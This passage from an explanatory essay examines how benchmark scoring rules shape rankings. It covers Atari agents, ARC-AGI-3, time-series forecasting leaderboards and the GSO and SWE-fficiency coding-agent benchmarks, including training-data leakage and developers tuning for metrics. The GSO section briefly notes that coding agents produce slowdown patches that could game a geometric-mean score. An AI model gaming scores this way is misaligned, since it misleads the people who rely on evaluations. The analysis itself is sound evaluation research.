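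Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean. As *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains, it pools the results of all training runs on all games and averages the middle 50%. For Simulus, with one run per game, it drops the six best and six worst games. The interquartile mean uses far more of the data than the median does, and no single game, such as Breakout or Zaxxon, can dominate it.

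The interquartile mean still ignores the lowest quarter of results, about 14 of the 57 games. MuZero is above human level on 51 games, so the six where it falls short are all ignored. Its interquartile mean would be the same if it had matched the human on those six.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of results above each possible score. Bellemare and colleagues had drawn similar curves in 2012. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, it is better at every level of difficulty that the normalized scores can express. If the curves cross, the profile is still accurate but doesn't give the ranking that a leaderboard needs. The curves for Agent57 and MuZero cross. Agent57 is ahead at the 30th percentile, but MuZero is ahead at the 40th, where it scores 1,173% and Agent57 scores 1,091%.

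Agarwal and colleagues also complained that most papers compared single figures and ignored the uncertainty from having only a few training runs. They recommend reporting intervals, and they found discrepancies when they re-examined published comparisons on Atari and two other suites. An interval helps to show whether a lead is due to luck, but not whether the averaging rule suits the question.

### World records as the reference

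In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde replaced the 2015 human reference scores with world records and concluded that the agents of the time were far from solving most of the games. Their benchmark, SABER, caps each score at twice the record.

Fan extended the records to all 57 games and found that the ranking of two agents can depend on the reference, even though their raw scores stay the same. MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H³ when the 2015 human is the reference, but a lower one when the world record is. Changing the reference can't change which agent wins any single game, but records exceed the 2015 human scores by more on some games than on others, so the median can fall on a different game. Fan helped develop GDI-H³ and so had an interest in using world records.

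World records are a better standard than the human-player baseline for calling an agent superhuman, but a few enormous scores can still inflate the mean. Agent57's mean is 126% of the record, which a few such scores could produce by themselves. Neither reference accounts for practice. Fan calculates that the 100 billion frames used to train Agent57 amount to 52.7 years of continuous play.

### Tuning for the median and choosing the games

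Fan points out that a developer can raise the median by adjusting an agent's settings for the games near the middle, even if the mean stays poor. For Simulus, improving in one game would be enough to move the median from below human level to above it. With 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th best scores, which for Simulus are 1.07 in Freeway and 0.43 in Bank Heist. If Simulus improved from 333 to 753 points in Bank Heist, which is human level, its median would rise from 0.75 to 1.03, while its mean would rise by about 1%. That improvement is plausible, because another agent that Lu and colleagues retrained, TWISTER, scores 1,222 in the same game.

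*Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) describes a rule among Atari researchers that the same agent must run with the same settings on every game. The rule, which resembles the one for SPEC's base score, forbids the crudest form of gaming, tuning the agent separately for each game. A developer can still pick common settings that suit the middle games.

Kooi and colleagues report an 80% performance gain for their method and focus on the median human-normalized score. A median over 57 games is the score on the 29th-best game, so a figure like this could come from a small group of games, and readers need the game-by-game results to check. In this case the improvement was broad, with more than 17 games improving by over 100% and only one getting worse by over 50%.

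Choosing which games to report can also change the result. On the 26 games in Lu and colleagues' tests, Simulus has a mean of 1.73 and TWISTER 1.41. Without Breakout, Demon Attack and Assault, TWISTER leads by 1.52 to 1.41. TWISTER also beats Simulus every time on 12 of the games.

The 2012 results show how this could happen without any dishonesty. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from a list. One method, DISCO, did reasonably well on the five but much worse on the unseen games. Reporting only the five would have made DISCO look competitive.

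Running all 57 games takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use small subsets. Kooi and colleagues tested some agents on Atari-3 and Atari-10, sets of three and ten games that other researchers had selected to represent the full 57. Fixing the subset in advance prevents a developer from choosing it after seeing the results. But a developer whose score depends on only three games has fewer games to tune for.

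### Superhuman at which game?

All these rules rest on the assumption that a high score in a game reflects skill at it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested this by changing the games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They edited the console's memory during play, mostly to make the games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball is heading for the agent.

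The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames each. On 17 games with changes of this kind, the average score of every type of agent fell significantly. IMPALA, one of the strongest, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison, and the other standard agents did worse.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. People scored higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze rather than an obvious simplification.

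Reliance on the opponent's paddle may explain the Pong result. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows roughly how high the ball is. Earlier work had found that agents learn to rely on the paddle and play worse once it stops being informative.

In this literature, "superhuman" means scoring more points than a particular person in one exact version of a game, usually after much more practice than the person had. It doesn't mean that the agent understands the game as a person would. The finding is limited because IMPALA still averaged above human level on the altered games, and none of the agents could practise them. But no choice of averaging rule or human reference would have revealed the weakness, because all of them use scores from the original games.

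### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, the newest prominent benchmark with a human reference, is designed to avoid several of these faults. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, and players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines a score based on how many actions an agent needs compared with a human.

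If a human needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the level score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

To penalize blind trial and error, the foundation squares the ratio of the human's actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% instead of 50%. An agent that needs ten times as many would get 1%, but to save money the foundation stops agents after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

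Later levels count for more because the first level is little more than a tutorial. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The final result is the unweighted average over all games.

The cap on the ratio deals with the Breakout problem. In the report's example, an agent finds a 2-action shortcut through a level that takes a human 20 actions. Without the cap, the ratio would be 10 and its square 100. However, the report is inconsistent about the highest possible level score. Its formula caps the ratio before squaring, which allows 132%, but its text gives 115%.

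The formula and the text can give different scores. If an agent is well ahead of the human on the first four levels but needs 25% more actions on the last, its game score is 100% by the formula and 98% by the text.

### A change of reference after the launch

The human baseline has already changed once. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at launch the second-best player set the baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize dropped this method because a player who made a lucky early choice could set a very demanding baseline. The original cap of 100% per level was also a problem, because people who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% for the game.

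The foundation therefore raised the cap to 1.15 and changed the reference from the second-best person to the median among the people who finished the level. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person took 16, the score of an agent that takes 20 rises from 25% to 64% with no change in how it plays.

Such a change can also reorder agents. Suppose two levels have equal weight, and agent A needs 20 and 40 actions to complete them while agent B needs 40 and 20. With a baseline of 10 actions on both levels, they tie at 16%. If the second baseline rises to 15, B leads by 31% to 20%. The cap limits the baseline's effect on scores at the top of the scale but not below human level, where all the agents were at launch. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

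Critics contrasted that figure with the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. On the forum LessWrong, *momom2's shortform* called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. A game qualifies if two of ten people can finish it, and the baseline ignores everyone who didn't finish a level. The 100% therefore means every game has some human solvers, while the 0.5% is an average of squared ratios. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also said the two figures aren't on the same scale.

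François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied to critics on Hacker News that the metric is meant to discount brute force and reward progress on harder levels, and that it follows a standard measure from robot navigation. He added that between two and eight of the ten people finished each game, usually at least five. Those completion rates are evidence that solving the games doesn't take exceptional ability, but they don't mean that 100% is the average human score.

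momom2 also objected that the metric is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best humans. That goes too far, since an agent that needs 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69% of the credit. But the metric does hide superhuman play, as momom2 says, because no game can score above 100%.

### Preparation, setups and the latest scores

The foundation took gaming seriously from the beginning. It published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, to show that results on those games prove nothing. Official scores come only from private games. The foundation also tested harnesses that researchers had designed with three of the public games in view. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the game and manages its memory. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model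 scored 0% with or without it.

For this reason, the official leaderboard at first gave models no harness. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that this held its models back. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it compress a long history. Both are general features rather than tricks for one game, so it is hard to distinguish fair setup from special preparation.

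The test setup has since affected scores more than most averaging rules could. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes. The same model scored 99.9% with another setup, called a Provider Adapter, according to a news report by EconoTimes (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with such an adapter by December. Tufa Labs won the separate competition for open-source systems with a score of 72.56%.

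These percentages compare only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring rule doesn't count internal computation, so an agent can consider any number of possible moves before making one. The foundation plots cost next to the score, which shows some of what the percentage leaves out.

The score also doesn't distinguish between agents that reach 100%. An agent that matches the human baseline on every level gets the same score as one that needs half as many actions, so further progress will be visible only in the raw action counts or on a harder set of games.

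## Time-series forecasting models: errors relative to a naive forecast

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales. Researchers train a general forecasting model, also called a time-series foundation model, once on a large collection of series. It then predicts new series without further training, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. Researchers usually compare these models with Seasonal Naive, one of the simplest possible forecasts, which repeats the value from one season earlier. If the season is a week, its forecast for next Monday's sales is last Monday's sales.

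GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are two leaderboards for these models. Salesforce runs GIFT-Eval, which covers 97 combinations of dataset, measurement frequency and forecast length. Researchers at Amazon did most of the work on fev-bench, which has 100 tasks from areas such as energy, retail and cloud computing. Both companies also enter their own models, Salesforce's Moirai and Amazon's Chronos.

### From errors to a skill score

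On each task, fev-bench divides the model's error by Seasonal Naive's error. A ratio of 0.5 means half the error. If r₁ to rₙ are the ratios on n tasks, then

skill score = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios of a model's error to Seasonal Naive's. Before averaging, *fev-bench* clips the ratios to between 0.01 and 100. In the paper's main results, the best model, Chronos-2, has a skill score of 47.3%, so its typical error is about 47% below Seasonal Naive's.

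The original *GIFT-Eval* paper (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) also divided errors by Seasonal Naive's, but its overall figures match arithmetic rather than geometric means. For example, Auto-Theta, a classical statistical method, has an average percentage-error ratio of 2.41 on the 43 configurations that track several quantities at once and 1.18 on the other 54. Its overall figure is 1.73, the arithmetic mean over all 97. The geometric mean would be about 1.62.

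A few very bad results can dominate an arithmetic mean of error ratios. For probability forecasts, Auto-Theta's average error was 41% higher than Seasonal Naive's, yet Auto-Theta had the better average rank, 15.2 against 16.6. Aksu and colleagues acknowledged that some datasets might disproportionately influence the averages. Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard later switched to the geometric mean, according to its file history.

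### Where the reference can still matter

Clipping the error ratios can make the ranking of models depend on the reference forecast, which otherwise cancels out, as the reference does in SPEC CPU's scores. Suppose a benchmark limits ratios to between 0.1 and 10, and one dataset is so regular that the reference's error is only 0.001. If model A's error is 0.02 and model B's is 0.08, their ratios are 20 and 80. Clipping reduces both to 10, so the models tie on this dataset even though B's error is four times A's.

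A second dataset, on which B is slightly better, then decides the ranking. Lower is better throughout this table.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's error | 0.02 | 0.6 | |
| B's error | 0.08 | 0.5 | |
| **First reference's error** | 0.001 | 1 | |
| A's ratio after clipping | 10 | 0.6 | 2.45 |
| B's ratio after clipping | 10 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| **Second reference's error** | 0.01 | 1 | |
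| A's ratio | 2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| B's ratio | 8 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

B leads with the first reference, and A leads with the second. fev-bench's wider limits would have kept the ratios of 20 and 80 distinct. Wide limits make the choice of reference matter less, but they give a single extreme result more influence.

The reference can also matter when a model fails to produce a forecast. fev-bench then gives the model Seasonal Naive's error on that task, a ratio of 1, so a different reference would give it a different error. A model whose error would have been four times Seasonal Naive's therefore gets a better score if it crashes.

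In July 2025, Salesforce changed its reference scores by correcting the results for Seasonal Naive and a similar simple forecast. According to Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* documentation, most models kept their places, but two near the bottom each dropped two places and another rose by one. These shifts may have occurred because the leaderboard also ranks models by their average rank and includes the simple forecasts as entrants.

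The error on each task also involves a reference. A task can contain thousands of series, and fev-bench divides each series' error by the average error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made over that series' past, then takes the arithmetic mean. Series with a very regular past therefore count for more, whichever model serves as the leaderboard's overall reference. GIFT-Eval's measure for probability forecasts instead adds up the errors in their original units and divides by the sum of the actual values, so a product that sells 10 units a day hardly affects the score if another sells 10,000.

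### The OpenMHC test

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the reference and the clipping limits matter on a real benchmark. The benchmark uses phone and watch data from 11,894 people and has three tracks: predicting 32 health and lifestyle outcomes, filling gaps in sensor records, and forecasting the next 24 hours of activity. Its skill score has the same formula and default clipping limits as fev-bench's. For metrics where higher is better, the score uses 1 minus the result as the error.

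For each track, Schuetz and colleagues tried three references with three clipping ranges: 0.001 to 1,000, 0.01 to 100 and 0.1 to 10.

| Track | References | Ratios clipped at the default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A linear model, XGBoost, MultiRocket | 0.0% |
| Filling gaps | Last value carried forward, linear interpolation, the mean | 1.8% |
| Forecasting | Seasonal Naive, AutoARIMA, AutoETS | 0.17% |

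All 27 combinations kept the same best model and the same top three in each track. This is good evidence that a well-built relative score can be stable, though some of the 27 results were easier to achieve than others. In the gap-filling track, the top four models scored 64.7%, 61.4%, 21.5% and 6.8%, so a modest change was unlikely to reorder them. The top three forecasting scores were much closer, between 35.9% and 37.6%, but the default limits clipped only about one ratio in 600.

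The prediction track was a harder test than its 0.0% suggests. Its overall scores match a plain average of the scores in five areas, such as medical conditions and sleep, rather than one geometric mean over all outcomes. The leading model, LSM-2, scored 41.1, −1.3, 27.0, 1.6 and 14.0 in the five areas, which average to its overall score of 16.5. Using an arithmetic mean at this last step lets the reference affect the ranking even when no ratio reaches the limits, but the top three stayed the same.

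Schuetz and colleagues rescored existing results without retraining any models, so their test doesn't show what developers would do if they aimed for the score. They also don't report whether the ranking below the top three changed, and they didn't try a reference chosen to be nearly perfect on one task.

Changing the ranking rule had more effect than changing the reference. In the prediction track, XGBoost came second and MultiRocket third by skill score, but they swapped places by average rank.

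### What the rule rewards

Because the geometric mean rewards proportional improvements, a huge gain on one dataset can improve the overall score as much as small gains on all of them. On a benchmark with 50 datasets, cutting the error on one dataset to a hundredth of its value multiplies the overall error by (1/100)^(1/50), or about 0.912. Cutting the error by about 9% on every dataset would have the same effect on the score, but the single large gain doesn't improve forecasts on the other 49 datasets.

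fev-bench's clipping limits this reward. If a model starts level with Seasonal Naive on a task, a hundredfold cut is the most that can count, and with 100 tasks it lowers the overall error by 4.5%. Aksu and colleagues describe no clipping for GIFT-Eval, and without it there is no limit to what a model can gain from one dataset.

Much smaller gains can change the order of close competitors. In fev-bench's main results, TiRex has a skill score of 42.6% and TimesFM-2.5 has 42.2%. TimesFM-2.5 could close that gap by roughly halving its error on a single task. The paper sensibly treats neither as the clear winner, because their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

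An arithmetic mean of error ratios would instead favor improving a model's worst results over perfecting its good ones. If a model's ratio is 0.5 on all 50 datasets, perfect forecasts on one of them would lower its average by only 2%. A model with one very large ratio could lower its average far more by reducing that ratio.

fev-bench also reports mean win rates, which ignore the size of each win. FlowState has a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS (73.3% against 69.7%) but a lower skill score (39.9% against 41.5%). One likely reason is that TabPFN-TS uses covariates, which are extra information such as planned promotions, while FlowState ignores them. On the 42 tasks where covariates change over time, they raise TabPFN-TS's skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%. A model can gain a lot this way on a minority of tasks without winning more often overall.

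### When the test data leaks into training

A model that has memorized the test values might cut the error on one dataset a hundredfold, which is hard to do otherwise. Both leaderboards use public data, which developers also collect for training.

Aksu and colleagues acknowledged that the training data of Moirai, Chronos and TimesFM partly overlapped with GIFT-Eval. They retrained Moirai without the overlapping data and compared it with the original. The overlap usually improved results on the affected datasets, especially for longer forecasts. Their main tables use the retrained Moirai but the original Chronos and TimesFM, so those two kept any advantage they had from the overlap.

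Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, found two kinds of leakage in existing evaluations. In the first, the same data appears in both training and testing. In the second, the training data includes series that are related to the test series and overlap with them in time. For example, a model trained on one shop's sales during a heatwave has learned something about a neighbouring shop's sales in the same week.

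In August 2025, after requests from several independent groups, Salesforce added a column to the GIFT-Eval leaderboard showing whether a model's training data included test data. It later added a "zero-shot" label for models that had also avoided the benchmark's own training data, and in October a column showing whether developers had published code to replicate their results. Developers fill in all of this information themselves. The labels let readers exclude models with leakage, but they don't change any scores.

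fev-bench does change the scores. Developers must declare every task whose dataset they used in training, and the benchmark replaces their results on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model with no declared overlap. Simply dropping the tasks would either score models on different sets of tasks or shrink the benchmark for everyone. When the fev-bench team dropped the 10 tasks with declared overlap, leaving out Moirai-2.0 because it had too many, the other models kept their order.

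*t₀* (2026) reports that t0-alpha's skill score fell from 42.9% to 42.2% when its results on the eight tasks its developers had declared were replaced with Chronos-Bolt's. This implies that Chronos-Bolt's errors on those tasks were about 16% higher than t0-alpha's. On the other 92 tasks, they were only about 6% higher, based on the Chronos-Bolt score in the fev-bench paper. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could the covariates that come with most of the eight tasks, which Chronos-Bolt ignores.

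Under the replacement rule, a developer also gains by declaring an overlap on any task where its model does worse than Chronos-Bolt. The declarations for Moirai-2.0 cover 28 tasks, so more than a quarter of the results behind its score are Chronos-Bolt's. Moirai-2.0 has a skill score of 39.3%, and Chronos-Bolt has 38.9%.

A bigger weakness is that a developer who hides an overlap keeps the benefit. The fev-bench paper says detecting leakage automatically is an open research problem, although developers of open-weight models publish lists of their training data. The rules also count an overlap only if the training and test data have the same frequency. A developer can therefore train on hourly electricity data and declare no overlap with a daily version of the same series, even though the hourly values determine the daily ones.

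A model can rank high without declared leakage. Chronos-2 ranked first in the fev-bench paper with no reported leakage. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a general tabular model with no fine-tuning on time series placed sixth among 29 methods.

Other benchmarks try to keep the answers out of training. *It's TIME* (2026) uses fresh datasets, but developers can train on them once they are public. *TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) presents a live platform where developers register forecasts before the outcomes exist. This prevents models from training on the answers, but the fev-bench team objects that developers may have to wait months for results, which makes such a test impractical for routine development.

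## GSO and SWE-fficiency: coding agents scored against an expert's speedup

GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks for coding agents, use an expert programmer's work as the reference, which is a stronger reference than the deliberately weak Seasonal Naive. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software. In both benchmarks, the agent receives a real open-source project, such as the numerical library NumPy, and a slow script that uses it. The agent has to edit the project to make the script run faster without breaking anything. The reference is the expert's patch, an edit that someone who works on the project has already made to speed it up.

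*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks from 10 projects, and *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 from nine. *GSO* compares agents with experts partly because the same patch can give quite different speedups on different machines. Timing the expert's patch on the same machine as the agent's should remove most of that difference.

### A threshold and an average

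In GSO, the agent sees one speed test, but the benchmark runs several. For each test, it divides the running time of the expert's version by that of the agent's version, then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. The agent succeeds at a task if the mean is at least 0.95 and its code still gives correct results. Its score is the percentage of tasks at which it succeeds.

SWE-fficiency has one timed script per task and gives partial credit. Its speedup ratio, SR, is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the script 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, SR is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001, which is called the floor. The overall score is the harmonic mean over all n tasks:

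score = n / (1/SR₁ + 1/SR₂ + … + 1/SRₙ)

The original running time appears in both speedups and cancels, so 1/SR is the agent's running time divided by the expert's. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, so its versions took on average 1 / 0.225 = 4.4 times as long as the experts'.

One task involves comparisons in pandas, a data-analysis library. The expert avoided a slow conversion and made the script 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that works only when no data are missing, which made the script 2.3 times as fast. That solution scores 0.11 (2.3/20.5) in SWE-fficiency and would score 0 under GSO's rule.

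If an agent submits no patch, or one that fails the correctness tests, SWE-fficiency scores the task as if the original code were still in place. A correct patch that slows the script down can therefore score worse than one that fails the tests.

### Why both use harmonic means

Shetty and colleagues explain their choice with a patch that has speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests.

| Mean | Result for speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 |
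|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 |
| Geometric | 10 |
| Harmonic | 0.2 |

If each test originally took 1 second, the two now take about 10 seconds together instead of 2. The harmonic mean correctly reflects this change in total time, but under the other two means, a patch that makes the code five times slower counts as a large improvement. Shetty and colleagues write that agents do produce patches like this and could game the geometric mean with them. They wanted a mean that drops sharply with slowdowns and barely rises with very large speedups.

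They also considered a risk-adjusted geometric mean, which lowers the score when speedups vary a lot. It equals exp(μ − γσ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithms of the speedups and γ sets the size of the penalty. They rejected it because it penalizes large gains as well as losses. With γ = 1, a patch that made one of two tests 1,000 times faster and left the other unchanged would score 0.08, which would look like a twelvefold slowdown.

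Ma and colleagues cite Smith and Eeckhout, whose argument for the harmonic mean is also based on total time. But both benchmarks apply the mean to ratios with the expert's version as the base, which changes what it rewards.

A patch as good as the expert's can fail on GSO because it speeds up different tests. Suppose the expert makes the first of two tests four times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, while an agent leaves the first unchanged and makes the second four times as fast. Compared with the original code, each has a harmonic mean speedup of 1.6. Compared with the expert, the agent's ratios are 0.25 and 4, and their harmonic mean is 0.47, so the agent fails. If the agent's patch were the reference, the expert would fail by the same margin.

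### What one task can do to the score

SWE-fficiency applies the harmonic mean across tasks as well, where a single very low ratio can decide the result. If an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and falls to the floor on one, its score is

498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33

An agent that took three times as long as the expert on every task would score slightly higher. Even if the first agent's code ran infinitely fast on the other 497 tasks, it would score only 498 / 1,000, or just under 0.5.

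An agent can get a ratio this low by leaving a task unedited, because its ratio is then 1 divided by the expert's speedup. An unedited task therefore adds 2 to the sum in the formula if the expert doubled the speed, 100 if the expert made the script 100 times as fast, and 1,000 at most. The tasks that experts sped up the most carry the most weight. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000.

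An agent that edits nothing scores 1 divided by the arithmetic mean of the experts' speedups, with any speedup above 1,000 counted as 1,000. So the harmonic mean limits the effect of the agent's extreme speedups, but the experts' can still dominate the score. Ma and colleagues set a floor of 0.001 to keep near-zero ratios from dominating, but that is too low for a suite of 498 tasks.

The score measures total time only for an unusual mix of work, in which each script runs often enough to take one second with the expert's patch. In that mix, the script with the 249,000-fold speedup would take almost three days with the original code. The floor reduces this to 1,000 seconds, which is still twice as long as the other 497 scripts take together with the experts' patches. Few users can have a workload like that, so the rule is hard to defend on the grounds that slow code makes people wait.

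### Changing only the expert

The order of two agents can also depend on how good the expert was. Suppose two scripts each start at 100 seconds. Agent A cuts each to 50 seconds. Agent B cuts the first to 20 and leaves the second at 100.

| Reference | Reference times | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant expert on script 1 | 1 s and 50 s | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| An ordinary expert on script 1 | 50 s and 50 s | 1.00 | 0.83 |
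| The original code | 100 s and 100 s | 2.00 | 1.67 |

The agents' code is the same in every row, but B leads if the expert found a 100-fold speedup on the first script, and A leads if the expert found only a twofold one.

The last row uses the equal-time harmonic mean that Eeckhout recommends, with the old version as the base. With that base, an unedited task adds 1 to the sum however well the expert did. The harmonic mean of the experts' speedups in SWE-fficiency is 2.64. If an agent matched them on every task except one with a 1,000-fold speedup, which it left unedited, it would score 2.63, a far more proportionate loss than a fall from 1 to 0.33. The drawback is that missing a 1,000-fold speedup would lower the score only slightly more than missing a tenfold one, which might not suit a benchmark meant to identify agents that can find such large speedups.

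### Eight agents on two leaderboards

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rules affect real results. They took the results published up to April 30, 2026, and rescored them task by task under different rules. Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, and each agent combines one language model with the same agent software, OpenHands. Ranks are in brackets.

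| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5 | Median SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% (5) | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 |
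| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% (6) | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% (8) | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 |

Eight agents form 28 pairs, and the official GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards order nine of those pairs differently. GPT-5, which is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency, is in five of those nine.

Some of this disagreement comes from the tasks rather than the scoring rules. When Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by the share of tasks on which an agent matched the expert, the number of pairs ordered differently than in GSO fell from nine to six. (They required a full match, which is slightly stricter than GSO's 95%.) When they scored both benchmarks with SWE-fficiency's rule, the number rose to eleven. If the rules were the only cause, using a common rule would have brought the two rankings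 much closer together in both cases.

The audit's strongest evidence is how much weight a few tasks have, where a task's weight is its share of the sum in the formula. If all 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency counted equally, any ten would account for 2% of the sum. Each agent's worst ten account for between 58.5% and 82.8%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for 33.6%. If the model had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to 0.339.

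This also affects the ranking. GPT-5 scores 0.157 to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.155, although GPT-5 beat the expert on fewer tasks (228 against 258) and has a lower median ratio. Opus 4.6 would have ranked above GPT-5 if it had matched the expert on any one task where its ratio was 0.026 or less.

It also affects how people read the headline result. Ma and colleagues write that agents on average achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup, a figure that comes from Claude Opus 4.5. That model reaches at least 98.6% of the expert's speedup on half of the tasks, and is far behind on a small number where the experts did extremely well. Readers who see only the average could wrongly conclude that even the best agents are far behind on most tasks.

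Raising the floor to 0.5 changes six of the eight ranks and reverses eight of the 28 pairs. Chen and colleagues chose this value so that the most an agent can lose on one task by falling short of the expert equals the most it can gain by beating the expert. With this floor, only three pairs are ordered differently than in GSO's ranking.

They don't propose 0.5 as the right value, and it has an obvious drawback. An agent that takes twice as long as the expert gets the same credit as one that takes 1,000 times as long. On a task where the expert achieved a 300-fold speedup, an agent with a 100-fold speedup would get no more credit than one that did nothing.

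### Repeated timings and repeated attempts

Ma and colleagues argue that differences in rank reflect real capability because the score varied by less than 0.5% when they timed the same patches three times on the same hardware. This shows that the timing is precise, but an agent may write a different patch on another attempt, and the main results use only one attempt per task.

Two sets of figures in the paper suggest that the score can change a great deal for other reasons:

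| | Main results | Stability test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The order is exactly reversed. The figures may come from different sets of patches or different versions of the benchmark, so they don't measure how much a second attempt would change the score. Even so, they show that precise timing isn't enough to make a ranking stable.

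### What the threshold hides

GSO's rule gives every task the same weight, so no single failure can lower an agent's score by more than one percentage point. But the rule measures only whether a patch reaches 95% of the expert's speedup. A patch that reaches 94% therefore scores the same as no patch, and a patch ten times as fast as the expert's scores no higher than one that just reaches the threshold.

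The scores also depend heavily on the threshold. In the original paper, Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for 70% of tasks but reached 95% of the expert's speedup on fewer than 5%. GSO's leaderboard plots each model's success rate at different thresholds, as performance profiles do for Atari agents.

In *SWE-fficiency*, a blog post about the benchmark, Ma and Reddi (2026) object to pass-or-fail scoring. They ask whether an agent should be counted as successful if it made a function only 1.1 times as fast when an expert made it 10 times as fast. This is a good argument against counting every improvement as a success, but it is weaker against GSO, where the agent's patch would fail.

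Ma and colleagues make a better argument in the paper, which is that percentages bunch up near 0% when tasks are too hard and near 100% when they become easy, whereas a ratio can keep rising after agents overtake experts. This is right in principle, since an agent that achieved twice the expert's speedup on every task would score 2. But one task at the floor keeps the score below 0.5, so only an agent with no bad failures can score above 1.

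Agents may reach GSO's maximum score fairly soon. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions to each benchmark and took the best patch for each task. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of the 450 tasks whose reference patches passed the checks described below. This measure is optimistic because no single agent succeeded on all 384. But even on the nine GSO tasks where every submission fell short, the best patch typically reached about 85% of the expert's speedup, and GSO's rule gives no credit for that.

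### What a developer would work on

Under GSO's rule, a developer gains most by finding tasks where the agent reaches just under 95% of the expert's speedup and improving those patches slightly. Under SWE-fficiency's rule, a developer gains most by improving the agent on the few tasks where the expert's speedup is very large. Claude Opus 4.5 beats the expert on 212 tasks. Making its code twice as fast on all of them would raise its score by at most about 5%, while matching the expert on its worst task would raise it by 51%. The tasks and the experts' patches are public, so developers can easily find out which tasks affect the score most.

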